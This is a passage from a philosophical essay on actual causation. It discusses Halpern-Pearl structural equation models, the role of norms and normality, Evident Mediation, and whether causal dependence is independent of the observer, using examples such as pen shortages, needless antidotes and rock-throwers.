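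Perhaps the best argument for the egalitarian concept is that people need it. A court may have to establish what harm a driver's negligence caused before it decides whether she is liable. A consequentialist judges acts by their results, so she has to know the results first. If wrongness made an act more of a cause, both would be assuming part of what they were trying to find out. Hitchcock argues on the other side that people look for causes to find things they could feasibly and properly change, and that norms help them do so. Both concepts seem useful, so usefulness alone doesn't show which one people express by "cause".

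The old answer works only where the effect depended on each candidate. It doesn't explain why the needless antidote is not a cause, because the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition puts the antidote on the full list of causes before anyone selects from it. Hall counts oxygen as a cause like any other, but he still used defaults to keep such antidotes off the list.

### The variable left out

Blanchard and Schaffer argue that norms influence how people think about causes and so belong to psychology. They think the isomorphic cases arise because theorists use models that leave too much out. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe argue that morality influences judgments about freedom and intention in much the same way. This supports Blanchard and Schaffer's view, because an influence that appears in so many kinds of judgment is probably not special to the concept of a cause.

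Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, shows what a fuller model does for the needless antidote. The simple model has S = max(N, G), where N = 1 means no poison and G = 1 means an antidote. We now add a variable K, which is 1 if the antidote neutralizes some poison. The equations become

K = (1 − N) × G and S = max(N, K).

The victim survives if there is no poison or the antidote neutralizes it. In the actual case there was no poison to neutralize, so N = 1, G = 1, K = 0 and S = 1. The two models give the same results under every intervention on the poison and the antidote.

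The new equations have the same form as those for the assassin with a backup, B = (1 − A) × R and D = max(A, B). The antidote corresponds to the backup's readiness and fails to be a cause for the same reason. Survival can depend on the antidote only if the coffee is poisoned. In that case, part (b) of the definition's main condition requires the victim to survive when the antidote is present and K is returned to its actual value of 0, but he dies in that situation.

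In the dry forest, FF = max(L, M) remains a good description, because the lightning and the match were each enough to start a fire. The match is still a cause, and the two stories no longer have the same equations. Halpern handles several other problem cases the same way. In each, the simple model fits two stories that people would judge differently, and adding a variable for the mechanism distinguishes them.

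Omissions make it harder to keep norms out of the model. In Bebb and Beebee's example, Jack promises to water Jon's houseplant but forgets, and it dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen had watered it, yet few people would say that her failure to do so killed it. Blanchard and Schaffer could exclude her with their rule that a variable should not have values we are unwilling to take seriously. Bebb and Beebee object that what we take seriously is a fact about us. We take the possibility of Jack watering the plant seriously at least partly because he promised to do it, so a norm left out of the definition still affects the choice of model. A theorist can avoid this by accepting that the Queen's omission was a cause, though one that nobody would mention, like the missing lion.

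### Evident Mediation

Blanchard and Schaffer require a model to include enough events to capture the "essential structure" of a situation, and they admit that this requirement is vague. If we can recognize essential structure only by noticing which model gives the intuitive verdict, the requirement explains very little. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald replaces it with a condition she calls Evident Mediation.

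A variable mediates between X and Z if it depends directly on X and Z depends directly on it. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, and we add a variable for whether the rock hits the glass. The window's equation now contains only the hit, because the throw affects the window only through the hit. This is full mediation, and omitting such a variable does no harm. Mediation is partial if X stays in the equation for Z alongside the new variable. K partially mediates between the poison and survival, because N appears in the equation for K, and both N and K appear in the equation for S.

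Evident Mediation requires a model to include every event whose variable would partially mediate between two variables already in the model, provided that the enlarged model would still be accurate. The reason is that an effect sometimes depends on a cause only if we hold fixed some other event that itself depends on the cause. For example, the victim's death depends on the assassin only if we hold fixed that the backup does nothing, so a model that leaves out what the backup does cannot represent that dependence.

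McDonald compares the needless antidote with two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. If X and Y represent their throws, the equation for the window is max(X, Y), which has the same form as S = max(N, G). Variables for the two hits would be full mediators, so we can leave them out, and both throws count as causes. The three-variable model of the antidote, however, omits K, which is a partial mediator, so Evident Mediation rejects that model. Once K is included, the antidote is not a cause, and the argument reaches this result without using any norm.

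The condition might be impossible to satisfy if it required a variable for everything that could stop a cue ball from sinking the eight ball, such as the ball being blocked, exploding or dissolving on the way. McDonald argues that it doesn't, because a variable for blocking mediates only if the model already includes something that could block the ball. On an empty table, nothing will block the ball whether or not anyone strikes it.

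It is harder to say what can count as a variable. In the dry forest case, we could define K as 1 if the match starts the fire without any help from the lightning. Then K = (1 − L) × M and FF = max(L, K). These equations are accurate, and K partially mediates between the lightning and the fire. If Evident Mediation required this variable, the match would no longer count as a cause, and the forest and antidote cases would again have the same equations. McDonald requires different variables to represent distinct events, but it isn't obvious that this excludes K. A natural reply is that neutralization is a chemical process, whereas "the match without the lightning" only means that one process occurred and another did not. This reply seems right and doesn't appeal to norms, but it means the theory needs an account of which events are genuine, which the equations don't provide.

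McDonald also concedes that we check for missing mediators partly by seeing whether the model's verdicts are intuitive. She answers that how we check a condition is different from what makes it true, and that someone who rejects a verdict should have to name the missing variable.

The case of the two conspiring bodyguards remains awkward, because their antidote still counts as a cause of survival even with K in the model. McDonald finds this verdict acceptable. People may hesitate to accept it because the first bodyguard deserves no credit for removing a danger that his own act produced. She allows that anyone who firmly rejects the verdict has a reason to prefer Gallow's theory, which uses defaults. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther consider Gallow's theory the strongest competitor to their own. But many people have no clear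 view about the bodyguard case, so it is a weak reason for putting norms into the definition of causation.

### Do extra variables always work?

Although Halpern adds the extra variable in the antidote case, he disagrees with Blanchard and Schaffer that normality is unnecessary. In one of his supporting examples, a Republican wins an election in which Jack, who would never vote for a Democrat, and Jill, who would never vote for a Republican, both stay home. The basic definition treats them alike, because if enough Republican voters had switched sides, a Democratic vote from either of them would have changed the result. It is more natural to say that Jill's staying home helped the Republican and Jack's did not. Halpern gets this answer by counting a Democratic vote from Jack as highly abnormal.

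In a stranger example from Jonathan Livengood, candidate A gets 17 votes, B gets 2 and C gets none. If eight of A's voters had chosen C, A would have had nine votes and C eight, and one of B's voters could have produced a tie by switching to C. Under the basic definition, each vote for B is therefore a cause of A's victory. If C had not been running, the votes for B would not have been causes.

These examples seem to need more than the equations, but the norms in them are among the least subjective. How likely Jack is to vote for a Democrat is a fact about Jack, whatever anyone thinks of his politics. Halpern also describes how to avoid ranking situations by treating firm supporters' preferences as part of the fixed background, which no contingency can change. He finds this too crude, since loyalty comes in degrees and someone has to decide how loyal a supporter must be to count as firm.

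His other reason is that adding variables may not always work. Under the original 2001 definition, a man who loads a gun that nobody fires could count as a cause of a prisoner's death from a different gun. Halpern and Pearl responded by strengthening part (b) of the definition. Halpern now proves that adding suitable variables could always have removed such unwanted causes without the stronger condition. But he has no corresponding theorem for normality, so there may be cases that can be resolved by normality but not by adding variables.

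He also proves that adding variables to a model can switch an event between being a cause and not being one indefinitely, which is awkward for anyone who relies on extra variables. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in some coffee when nobody else is around, and the model has variables only for the antidote and the victim's survival. The antidote is not a cause. If we add a variable for an assassin who might have poisoned the coffee but didn't, the antidote becomes a cause, because the victim's survival would have depended on it if he had. If we add a variable for the neutralizing of his poison, the antidote stops being a cause. Adding a second possible assassin makes it a cause again, and so on without end. Yet each model gives the same results as the one before it for every intervention on the variables they share.

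Halpern uses normality to stop the alternation. If it is abnormal for the new variables to take values other than those their equations give them, then adding variables can never turn a single event from a non-cause into a cause. But McDonald's condition, Evident Mediation, also stops this particular series. Every model in which the antidote is a cause includes a possible poisoning but omits the variable for neutralizing that poison, so none of those models is apt. Her examples don't show whether the condition would stop every such series; settling that requires a proof.

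### Two stories in one cup

Some critics doubt that normality improves the definition. Rosenberg and Glymour say in *Joseph Y. Halpern, Actual Causality* that it compromises the basic idea of holding some things fixed, changing the cause and seeing whether the effect changes. Tomasz Wysocki argued in 2023 that normality doesn't even solve the problem of isomorphic cases. Joining two such cases can produce a story that no ranking of situations by normality handles correctly.

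A simple example, not one of Wysocki's own, shows how this can happen. An assassin has a packet of sugar and a packet of poison and is going to pour one of them into the victim's coffee. He loses his nerve and uses the sugar. A bodyguard adds an antidote, which is sweet. The poison is not sweet, but either the sugar or the antidote is enough to sweeten the coffee. The victim drinks it and lives.

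Let N be 1 if the assassin uses sugar and 0 if he uses poison, and let G be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote. T is 1 if the coffee tastes sweet, and S is 1 if the victim survives. The equations are

T = max(N, G) and S = max(N, G).

The antidote seems to have helped make the coffee sweet, just as the match helped burn the dry forest, but it seems wrong to say that it helped keep the victim alive. Yet both claims have the same witness, a situation in which there is poison but no antidote, the coffee isn't sweet and the victim dies. The antidote therefore caused both the sweetness and the survival if that situation is at least as normal as what happened, and neither if it isn't. Grading doesn't separate the claims either, because they share a best witness. We could hold the victim's survival fixed while testing for sweetness, but that gives an even odder situation, in which he drinks poison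 with no antidote and lives.

A defender of normality can reply that N combines the sugar and the poison in one variable. With separate variables, the witness for sweetness can be a cup of plain coffee, which is normal, while any witness for survival still has to contain poison. This reply works, but only because it changes the variables. Adding K to the original model also works, and it needs no normality ranking. The antidote then affects survival only by neutralizing poison, and it never neutralized any, but it still affects the taste directly.

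The example counts more against theories that rank whole situations by normality than against theories that give each variable its own default. On Hitchcock's test, survival is a default but sweetness is not, so he can treat the two effects differently even though their equations match.

### From judgments to causation

McDonald argues that causation itself need not depend on norms, even if norms are part of the ordinary concept of a cause. She considers two reasons someone might think otherwise.

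One reason to include norms in the definition is that a theory of causation should match people's intuitions about cases, and these intuitions depend on norms. McDonald accepts this requirement, which she calls the intuition desideratum, but she adds a property desideratum, which requires that whatever a theory identifies with causation have the properties people take causation to have. She thinks people take causation to be independent of minds, a relation that would have held in roughly the same way if humans had never evolved. A theory that includes departmental policies may match people's verdicts about the pens, but the relation it describes is not independent of minds.

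McDonald believes that her theory can meet both requirements, because it treats causation as relative to a set of background possibilities, and norms influence only which set people have in mind. In the pen story, people consider the possibility that the professor leaves his pen on the desk but not the possibility that the assistant does. If each person's act were just given an alternative, it would be not taking a pen in both cases, which, as Bebb and Beebee note, could not explain why people judge the two differently.

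The property desideratum may not carry much weight, however. McDonald herself allows that intuitions about particular cases could be more reliable than intuitions about causation in general. She also gives no survey evidence that most people think of causation as independent of minds, whereas thousands of people have given verdicts that follow norms. It also isn't clear what the general intuition is about. Someone who is sure that fires had causes before there were people may be thinking of how fires depend on lightning and oxygen. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) can accept that fires depended on these things before there were people, since they make only actual causation depend partly on norms.

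The normative theories also have no clear advantage in matching intuitions about cases. Livengood and colleagues compared three theories with untrained people's judgments: the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition, Hitchcock's theory of defaults, and Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering. They argue that all three fail. The Halpern-Pearl definition treats the professor and the assistant alike. A theory that uses typicality has trouble explaining why people call someone *more* of a cause if he usually takes pens.

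Livengood and colleagues would keep norms about what people are allowed to do, but their argument weakens the case for a normative definition. If adding normality to the equations still doesn't produce people's ordinary causal judgments, defenders of the definition can't claim those judgments as a clear success. Someone who leaves norms to psychology also has to explain the judgments, but doesn't have to derive them all from a single definition.

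### What infants see

The other reason concerns why people have a concept of actual causation. Someone who knows the dependence structure of a situation, and what happened in it, can explain and predict a great deal without that concept. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that the concept is worth having only if it uses norms, because norms help people identify what they might sensibly change. If so, a theorist who defines actual causation without norms is describing a relation for which people have no concept.

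McDonald replies that people might have a concept because of how they learn rather than because of what it does for them. She draws on experiments that Albert Michotte published in 1946. In a typical display, one object moves toward another and stops on contact, and the second immediately moves off in the same direction. People see the first object launch the second, unless there is a gap between them or a long enough delay.

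McDonald calls contact and timing singular cues, meaning signs of causation that someone can observe in a single event without comparing it with others. Norms apply to kinds of events, so one has to classify an act to see that it is unusual or forbidden, or a part to see that it is malfunctioning. Because infants rely on singular cues in their earliest causal learning, McDonald proposes that children start with the concept of a relation between two particular events that involves no norms. Norms may become part of the concept as children grow up, but she thinks the simplest explanation is that the concept refers to the same relation throughout.

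Infants can plausibly use contact and timing without consulting norms. McDonald allows that norms might influence which cues infants notice, and says that testing this would require experiments.

A child's ability to recognize causes may not show what causation is. A toddler can recognize coins by their shape and shine without knowing that they are money only because people accept them as money. A child could likewise recognize causes by contact and timing even if causation sometimes depends on norms. When one ball knocks another across a table, theories with and without norms will usually identify the same cause, so a child's success with such cases doesn't support one over the other.

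Infants and adults may be thinking about different relations. Michotte's displays show one thing pushing another. But adults also say that a neighbor's failure to water some flowers killed them, and that Peter helped cause a spill by pushing away the man who was about to catch the bottle. Neither cause touches the thing it affects. Infants may recognize something closer to what Gallow calls production, in which an unbroken process leads from cause to effect, than to actual causation in general.

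McDonald's own theory also faces a difficulty, because it holds that causation is relative to a set of alternative possibilities. If infants need to look at only a single event, their early concept of causation seems to involve alternatives no more than norms. She could answer that children may refer to a relation without knowing its full nature, as people talked about water before they knew chemistry. That answer is reasonable, but a defender of norms can give it too.

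The evidence from infants weakens the claim that only a normative concept could be worth having, since learners seem to manage well without norms at first. But it doesn't establish which relation adults refer to when they say that the professor caused the problem. McDonald accepts that there is a norm-dependent relation of the kind Halpern and Hitchcock describe, as well as one that doesn't involve norms. She disputes which of them should be called "actual causation".

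## Does it help to separate objective dependence from actual causation?

McDonald's dispute with the normative theorists is partly about terminology. Both sides accept that the receptionist's problem depended on the professor and the assistant, and that norms lead people to pick out the professor. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that if we separate the dependence from the selection, causation in general remains objective even if actual causation does not. They make this reply in three papers, each with a different emphasis.

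In their paper on the art of modeling, Halpern and Hitchcock trace the subjectivity first to the choice of variables. The world determines the equations once someone has chosen the variables, but people can reasonably choose different variables and so reach different causal judgments. In their paper on compact representations, the causal model represents the "objective core of causation", and actual causation is a further relation that depends on both that core and what is normal. They make their boldest claim in the paper on graded causation, that actual causation is "the wrong place to look for objectivity". They describe it there as a specialized notion that people use after the fact to assign causal responsibility. They think philosophers have mistaken it for causation in general, partly because English uses the plain verb "cause" for it.

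Halpern and Hitchcock are arguing against Lewis, who starts from objective dependence among events, defines an equally objective relation of actual causation in terms of it, and says we then select "the" cause according to our interests. Halpern and Hitchcock also start from objective dependence and agree that interests guide selection, but they use the considerations that guide selection to help define actual causation too. They say the two views differ only about "which side of the line the concept of actual causation falls on".

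### Two observers and one shortage of pens

Suppose Ruth and Owen work in the philosophy department. They know that Professor Smith and an assistant took the last two pens, and that the policy requires professors to buy their own. Ruth judges by the policy. Owen thinks the policy is unfair, because the assistants have a cupboard full of pens down the hall and the professors have none. He regards it as normal for professors to take pens from the desk and abnormal for assistants to do so.

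Let PS be 1 if Professor Smith takes a pen, AA be 1 if the assistant takes one, and PO be 1 if the receptionist has a problem. Ruth and Owen accept the same equation, PO = min(PS, AA), so they agree about all four combinations:

| PS | AA | PO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

But they rank the situations in opposite orders. Writing each situation as (PS, AA, PO), their rankings are

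Ruth: (0, 1, 0) ≻ (1, 1, 1) ≻ (1, 0, 0)

Owen: (1, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 1, 1) ≻ (0, 1, 0).

The witness for the professor is (0, 1, 0), in which only the assistant takes a pen. Ruth ranks it above what happened, so on Halpern and Hitchcock's definition she should call the professor a cause. Owen ranks it below what happened, so he should not. The verdicts are reversed for the assistant, whose witness is (1, 0, 0).

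| Claim | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Without the professor's act, there would have been no problem | True | True |
| Without the assistant's act, there would have been no problem | True | True |
| The professor's act caused the problem | True | False |
| The assistant's act caused the problem | False | True |

We could test the first two claims by putting two pens back on the desk, having one person leave theirs alone, and seeing whether the receptionist can write down a message. No experiment of this kind would settle the other two claims.

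The disagreement could be milder. If Ruth held only that assistants *may* take pens, and Owen held only that professors may, each would count both acts as causes, but they would disagree about which was the greater cause.

### Keeping norms out of the counterfactuals

The separation works only if Ruth's and Owen's norms make no difference to what would have happened. If Owen's view of fairness could change whether the receptionist would have had a pen, he and Ruth would no longer share a dependence structure. Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this because they apply their normality ordering only after the equations have determined every counterfactual. This works whether the equations summarize counterfactuals that we could explain in non-causal terms, as Hall suggests, or describe basic mechanisms, as Pearl holds.

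The psychology that Hitchcock and Knobe propose in *Cause and Norm* has the same division, because norms affect which counterfactuals people find relevant but not which ones are true. They imagine a journal sending their manuscript to a reviewer who rejects it because he thinks nobody should write "and" more than three times on a page. They would immediately wonder what a more ordinary reviewer would have said, but not what would have happened if the reviewer had written a catchy pop song about the manuscript, even though that question may also have a true answer.

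Menzies, by contrast, lets defaults help determine which counterfactuals are true. As a rough illustration, suppose we ask what would happen if the assistant took a pen on an otherwise normal day. Ruth thinks a professor leaves the pens alone on a normal day, so she says there would be no problem. Owen thinks a professor takes one, so he says there would be a problem. They answer the same counterfactual question differently because they are imagining different days, and each could accept the other's answer once they had said which day they meant. They would still agree about Monday, when Smith did take a pen. So a theory like Menzies's shows that some counterfactuals depend on norms, but not that all do. Halpern and Hitchcock need only the counterfactuals that hold the actual circumstances fixed and change one thing by intervention.

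Huber (2013) raises a different challenge in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, where he proposes a single ordering to represent both the equations and normality. He says that theories with a separate, partly subjective normality ordering meet with "incredulous stares", because actual causation seems objective. His ordering measures how distant one situation is from another, and a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in all the closest situations where its antecedent does. The ordering must respect the equations, so a situation that breaks one equation is closer than one that breaks the same equation and another, and breaking an equation early in a causal chain adds more distance than breaking one later. Huber proves that the ordering contains all the information in the equations, so a theorist doesn't have to state them separately.

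An ordering based only on normality would give wrong answers, as Huber shows with the dry forest. The most normal situation without a dropped match is one with no lightning and no fire. If the most normal situations were also the closest, there would have been no fire without the match. But the lightning would still have struck and burned the forest. Huber therefore adds a second condition, which ties the ordering to what actually happened.

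Halpern and Hitchcock admire the result but give an example where the two orderings must differ. Smith ignores policies, so he would take a pen even if the department chair adopted the policy on pens. That counterfactual is true only if the situation where she adopts the policy and he takes a pen is *closer* than the one where she adopts it and he leaves the pens alone. But his act violates a norm only if the second situation is *more normal*. A single ordering can't rank the two situations both ways. Huber briefly discusses cases like this and, according to Halpern and Hitchcock, prefers the simplicity of a single ordering to relying on intuitions about what is normal.

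The drawback of that choice is that an ordering that gets the counterfactuals about Smith right cannot distinguish him from the assistant, because the problem depended on both in the same way. But this gives no reason to think that dependence itself involves norms. Huber wants his ordering to be as objective as counterfactuals are, so his proposal challenges only the part of Halpern and Hitchcock's account that relies on norms.

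### What a norm-laden concept is for

Even if dependence is objective and norms are a separate matter, Hitchcock and Knobe see a use for a concept that mixes them. They give the example of a student who has failed a test. She would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, if the Earth's gravity had suddenly weakened or if she had drunk less the night before. All three counterfactuals may be true, but only the last is useful to her. Hitchcock and Knobe think judgments of actual causation direct people's attention to what they *should* change, out of everything in the dependence structure that they *could* change to get a different outcome.

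Hitchcock and Knobe claim that people's ordinary criteria for calling something a cause tend to pick out good targets for intervention, which makes a concept with those criteria worth having. They don't define a cause as a good target for intervention, and people who call the professor the cause need not be asking where it would be best to intervene. Hitchcock and Knobe give a separate reason for each kind of norm.

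Statistical norms matter because a remedy should work again. Authors whose paper went to the reviewer who hates "and" could try to get a different reviewer next time or write papers with almost no "and" in them. Either would have saved this paper, but only the first is a sensible general policy, since few reviewers share his views. The same reasoning applies to good outcomes. In the drug story, a hospital that wanted more patients to get the drug would have to encourage the doctors, since it would gain little by encouraging pharmacists, who sign such requests anyway.

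Moral norms matter even when two remedies would work equally well. The department could stop professors from taking pens, or let them continue and make the assistants go without. Stopping the professors corrects a wrong, while restricting the assistants makes people who did nothing wrong bear the consequences.

Making up for a failure of proper function by changing another part of the system can have side effects. When Lauren forgets to oil the machine, the factory could have Jane do it instead, but then Jane might neglect her own work. The two would also have to coordinate, or Jane would have to know how to check whether the machine needed oil. Nobody needs to understand the whole factory if everyone sticks to the original design.

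Hitchcock and Knobe accept that these criteria won't always find the best intervention. In 2012, Hitchcock gave a more general account of the concept's use, which the psychologist Tania Lombrozo had also reached independently. On this account, causal claims highlight dependence that is portable, meaning it would also hold in many other circumstances. Fires depend on lit matches wherever there is oxygen, which is nearly everywhere people go, but they depend on oxygen only where something is ready to ignite.

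Portability can't replace the other reasons as a more objective basis for actual causation, even though it needs no moral judgment. Professors and assistants both typically take pens, so on most days the problem would depend on either of them, and neither dependence is more portable. To choose the professor as the cause, we need the policy or a judgment about fairness. Portability also varies with the range of circumstances we consider. Someone who designs oxygen-free laboratory chambers will care about different circumstances than a forest ranger will.

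### Does the reply change the subject?

A critic can accept all this and still be dissatisfied. She asked whether it is an objective fact that the professor caused the problem, and Halpern and Hitchcock answer that it is an objective fact that the problem depended on him. But by their own account, "cause" in a sentence like hers expresses actual causation. So they have conceded the point she asked about and defended the objectivity of dependence instead.

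Her complaint is fair, within limits. If she feared that nothing about causes would hold without observers, the reply answers her with the shared table of four combinations, but it does not help if she wanted "the professor caused the problem" to be true or false whatever anyone's norms are. Halpern and Hitchcock can point out that "cause" has other uses. "Smoking causes cancer" is not a claim of actual causation, so defending the objectivity of such claims is not a change of subject for everyone.

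Disagreement is also hard to explain if each causal claim is true relative to the speaker's own ranking. When Owen says that the professor did not cause the problem, he seems to contradict Ruth, but on this view their claims would be compatible. A defender of this view can say that they still disagree about whose behavior the department should change. That fits the purpose Hitchcock and Knobe describe, but it makes the dispute about causes largely a dispute about what to do.

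### Who broke the bottle?

Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of that name, object that normality damages a definition that worked well without it. Their main example is a standard one. Suzy and Billy, both accurate, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the bottle, and BS be 1 if it shatters. The equations are

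SH = ST, BH = min(BT, 1 − SH) and BS = max(SH, BH).

Halpern's modified definition, which holds other variables only at their actual values, correctly makes Suzy's throw a cause. If we hold BH at 0, since Billy's rock never hit, and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole. But in this witness an accurate Billy throws at an intact bottle and misses, which seems less normal than what happened. If witnesses must be at least as normal as the actual situation, Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause by itself. Halpern answers that the miss is not so abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour think he says so only because he needs it to be true.

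The 2005 definition, on which Halpern and Hitchcock build, can avoid this problem because it also allows a witness in which neither child throws, which is not abnormal. But the problem returns if a machine that reliably throws and hits replaces Billy, a variation Halpern considers. Every witness for Suzy's throw then includes a machine that fails to throw or misses. By the usual guidelines, none of these situations is at least as normal as what happened, so her throw again doesn't count as a cause. A theorist can restore it as a cause by giving the machine's failure little weight, but Rosenberg and Glymour object to this kind of adjustment.

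The extra clause also has trouble with expected behavior. A gardener waters her plants, as she always does, and they survive. The witness, in which she neglects them and they die, is less normal than what happened, so the clause implies that her watering did not cause them to survive. Halpern responds by grading candidate causes, comparing her watering with others, such as the sunshine. In a similar case, where a doctor treats his own patient, Halpern and Hitchcock use a witness in which no doctor was ever assigned to the patient. Rosenberg and Glymour review several such revisions by Halpern and conclude that normality becomes a "quagmire".

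These objections don't undermine the objectivity of dependence, but they show that calling actual causation "the wrong place to look for objectivity" is too sweeping. Ruth and Owen could disagree about every rule of conduct and still agree that Suzy's rock broke the bottle. That fact doesn't depend on norms, and it goes beyond the equations, which would be the same if Suzy had stayed at home. It is also worth knowing. A coroner who learns which of two poisons killed someone learns which process took place, whatever she thinks of the poisoners.

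The form of the definition also limits what norms can do. The normality clause is an extra requirement, so it can remove a single event from the list of causes but can never add one. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeler could make any causal claim false by ranking the actual situation as more normal than all the witnesses. But she could not use a ranking to make Billy's throw a cause, or to make a student who never went near the desk a cause of the shortage of pens. Removing a single event can allow a joint cause that contains it, as with Suzy and Billy under the modified definition, but every event in the joint cause must still have played a part in the test.

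### One concept or several?

Some of these difficulties may arise because theorists use one concept for too many purposes. In *Actual Causation*, Fischer (2021) distinguishes total, path-changing and contributing causes. An event is a total cause if the effect simply depends on it. An event is a path-changing cause if the effect depends on it when we hold fixed certain other consequences of changing it. The assassin with a backup is a path-changing cause of the death, because saving the victim requires two interventions, one to stop him and one to stop the backup.

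The distinction helps with another of Halpern's examples, which Rosenberg and Glymour also discuss. A flips a switch left or right. B sees this and flips a second switch the same way, because a bulb lights only if the two switches match. Halpern's intuition is that B's action caused the bulb to light and A's did not, but none of his first few versions of normality gives this result. Fischer's definitions distinguish the two actions without appealing to a norm. B's action is a total cause, since the bulb would have stayed dark if B had flipped the other way. A's is only a path-changing cause, because B would have matched A in either direction.

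Fischer also thinks causal claims have more than one function. Some guide intervention, as Hitchcock and Knobe hold, while others indicate who is responsible. These two functions can call for citing different causes. Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock about a neighbor, known to be unreliable, who is asked to water some flowers. If her unreliability makes her less of a cause, can people escape responsibility by getting a reputation for negligence? Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that she is just as much to blame, but that people would see her as less of a cause and assign some causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing her. Someone deciding whom to reproach will look to the neighbor, while someone who wants the flowers to survive next summer will tell the homeowner to ask somebody else.

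If two people disagree because one is asking about blame and the other about prevention, they can clear up the disagreement by saying so. Fischer's pluralism therefore explains some apparent subjectivity as ambiguity. It doesn't explain all of it, since Ruth and Owen might both be asking how to prevent the next shortage. For cases like theirs, Fischer defends including defaults in causal models because this separates disagreement about the causal structure from disagreement about which possibilities are relevant.

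### Arguing about norms

Halpern and Hitchcock may concede too much when they call the norm-dependent part of actual causation subjective, because people can criticize norms with reasons, and the law has settled ways of doing so. Halpern and Hitchcock note that a court could judge a seat belt that broke in a crash to be a cause of the death if the belt fell short of the legal standard for strength. If the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force, the court would look to the circumstances of the accident instead. Contracts also supply norms, and in negligence cases courts ask what a reasonable person would have done. A juror who privately thinks the seat belt standard is too strict may not apply her own.

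Ordinary life has fewer settled standards, though the purpose of the concept supplies some. If causal judgments should direct us to good interventions, then Ruth and Owen can ask which remedy would work and what drawbacks it would have. If the cupboard down the hall turns out to be empty, Owen loses his main reason for thinking that the assistants should leave the pens on the desk alone.

But what counts as a good intervention depends on what people want. Hitchcock and Knobe describe a company with corrupt owners that makes dolls few families can afford. Breaking its rules might not be morally wrong, but people who want to keep the factory running can still use the rules to decide what to fix. Someone who wants the factory to close doesn't have that reason to follow them. Ruth and Owen could likewise agree about the cupboard, the cost of pens and the effects of every possible policy, but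 disagree about whether the professors' convenience matters as much as the assistants'. They could then give different answers about who caused the problem, even with no factual question left to investigate.

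## Is the dependence structure itself independent of the observer?

Ruth and Owen disagreed about who caused the shortage of pens, but they accepted the same equation. Halpern and Hitchcock regard the dependence it describes as objective. But they also say that the world determines the equations only once somebody has chosen the variables, and they call that choice subjective. If the choice affects what depends on what, the supposedly objective part of their account depends on the observer too.

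### One accident, four experts

Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the choice of variables with a serious road accident. A traffic engineer says bad road design caused it, and an educator says poor driver training did. A sociologist points to the pub near the highway where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup with his girlfriend. Halpern and Hitchcock think that all four answers are reasonable and that an appropriate choice of variables can accommodate each.

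Suppose for simplicity that the crash needed all four conditions. Let R be 1 if the road is badly designed, T be 1 if the driver's training was poor, P be 1 if the pub is open, G be 1 if his girlfriend has left him and C be 1 if he crashes. Then C = min(R, T, P, G). The engineer's model contains only R and C, so her equation is C = R. The psychologist's equation is C = G. Each follows from the longer equation, given that the other three conditions were present, so the two accounts are compatible. The engineer can accept that the driver would have got home if the pub had been shut. Her model can't express that claim because it has no variable for the pub, but it doesn't contradict it.

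So people choose the variables but not the equations. Similarly, a doctor can choose whether to take a patient's temperature or blood pressure, but can't choose the reading. If the four experts combined their models, each of the four conditions would be a but-for cause. The experts mention different causes because they chose different variables, and that gives none of them a reason to say that the others are wrong.

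Some choices of variables don't work at all. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a homeowner finds that his front door is stuck and opens only with a solid push. To model whether the door opens, we need only a variable that is 1 if he gives a solid push and 0 if he doesn't. But he has also forgotten to disarm the alarm, and any push sets it off. When the variable is 0, the alarm sounds if he pushed normally and stays silent if he didn't push. No equation can give the state of the alarm from this variable, so we need a variable with three values, for no push, a normal push and a solid push. The facts therefore determine an equation only if the variables distinguish enough cases. Whether they do is also a matter of fact, which the homeowner can discover by pushing the door.

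Halpern and Hitchcock give other ways to criticize a choice of variables. Two variables shouldn't stand for logically related events, such as Martha saying "hello" and Martha saying "hello" loudly, because no intervention could make her do the second without the first. A variable's values may also presuppose some fact. Suppose Jones dies just before his 80th birthday, and D is 1 if he dies then and 0 if he goes on living. Both values of D presuppose that he was born, so if we add a variable for whether he was born, neither value fits the case in which he wasn't. A modeler who uses D therefore can't conclude that being born caused Jones's death.

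These rules exclude many bad models but leave more than one good one. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this: "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables." So far that seems harmless, because the good models of the accident agree.

### Can more detail keep reversing the verdict?

Halpern and Hitchcock also worried that repeatedly adding variables to a model could make the verdict on an event alternate forever between "cause" and "not a cause". A lawyer could then object to any model the other side used, because one more variable would reverse the verdict. In 2010 they left open when this could happen. Halpern later proved that the alternation can continue without end, as in the series of assassins and antidotes described earlier. His general construction is more surprising because it starts with two unrelated events.

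One model is a conservative extension of another if it adds variables without changing the result of any intervention on the old ones. Halpern proved that there is an infinite sequence of models, M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, each a conservative extension of the one before, and a single context in which A = 1 is a cause of B = 1 in the odd-numbered models but not in the even-numbered ones. The theorem uses the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition, without normality.

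- In M₀, outside conditions set A and B to 1, and neither affects the other. A = 1 is not a cause of B = 1.
- M₁ adds a variable X, which outside conditions also set to 1, and the equation for B becomes B = max(A, X). Because X is 1, B is 1 whatever A is, just as in M₀. But if we set X to 0, B depends on A, so A = 1 is now a cause, as the match was in the dry forest.
- M₂ adds a variable Y with the equation Y = X. B is now 1 except in two cases: when A, X and Y are all 0, and when A is 1 but X and Y differ.

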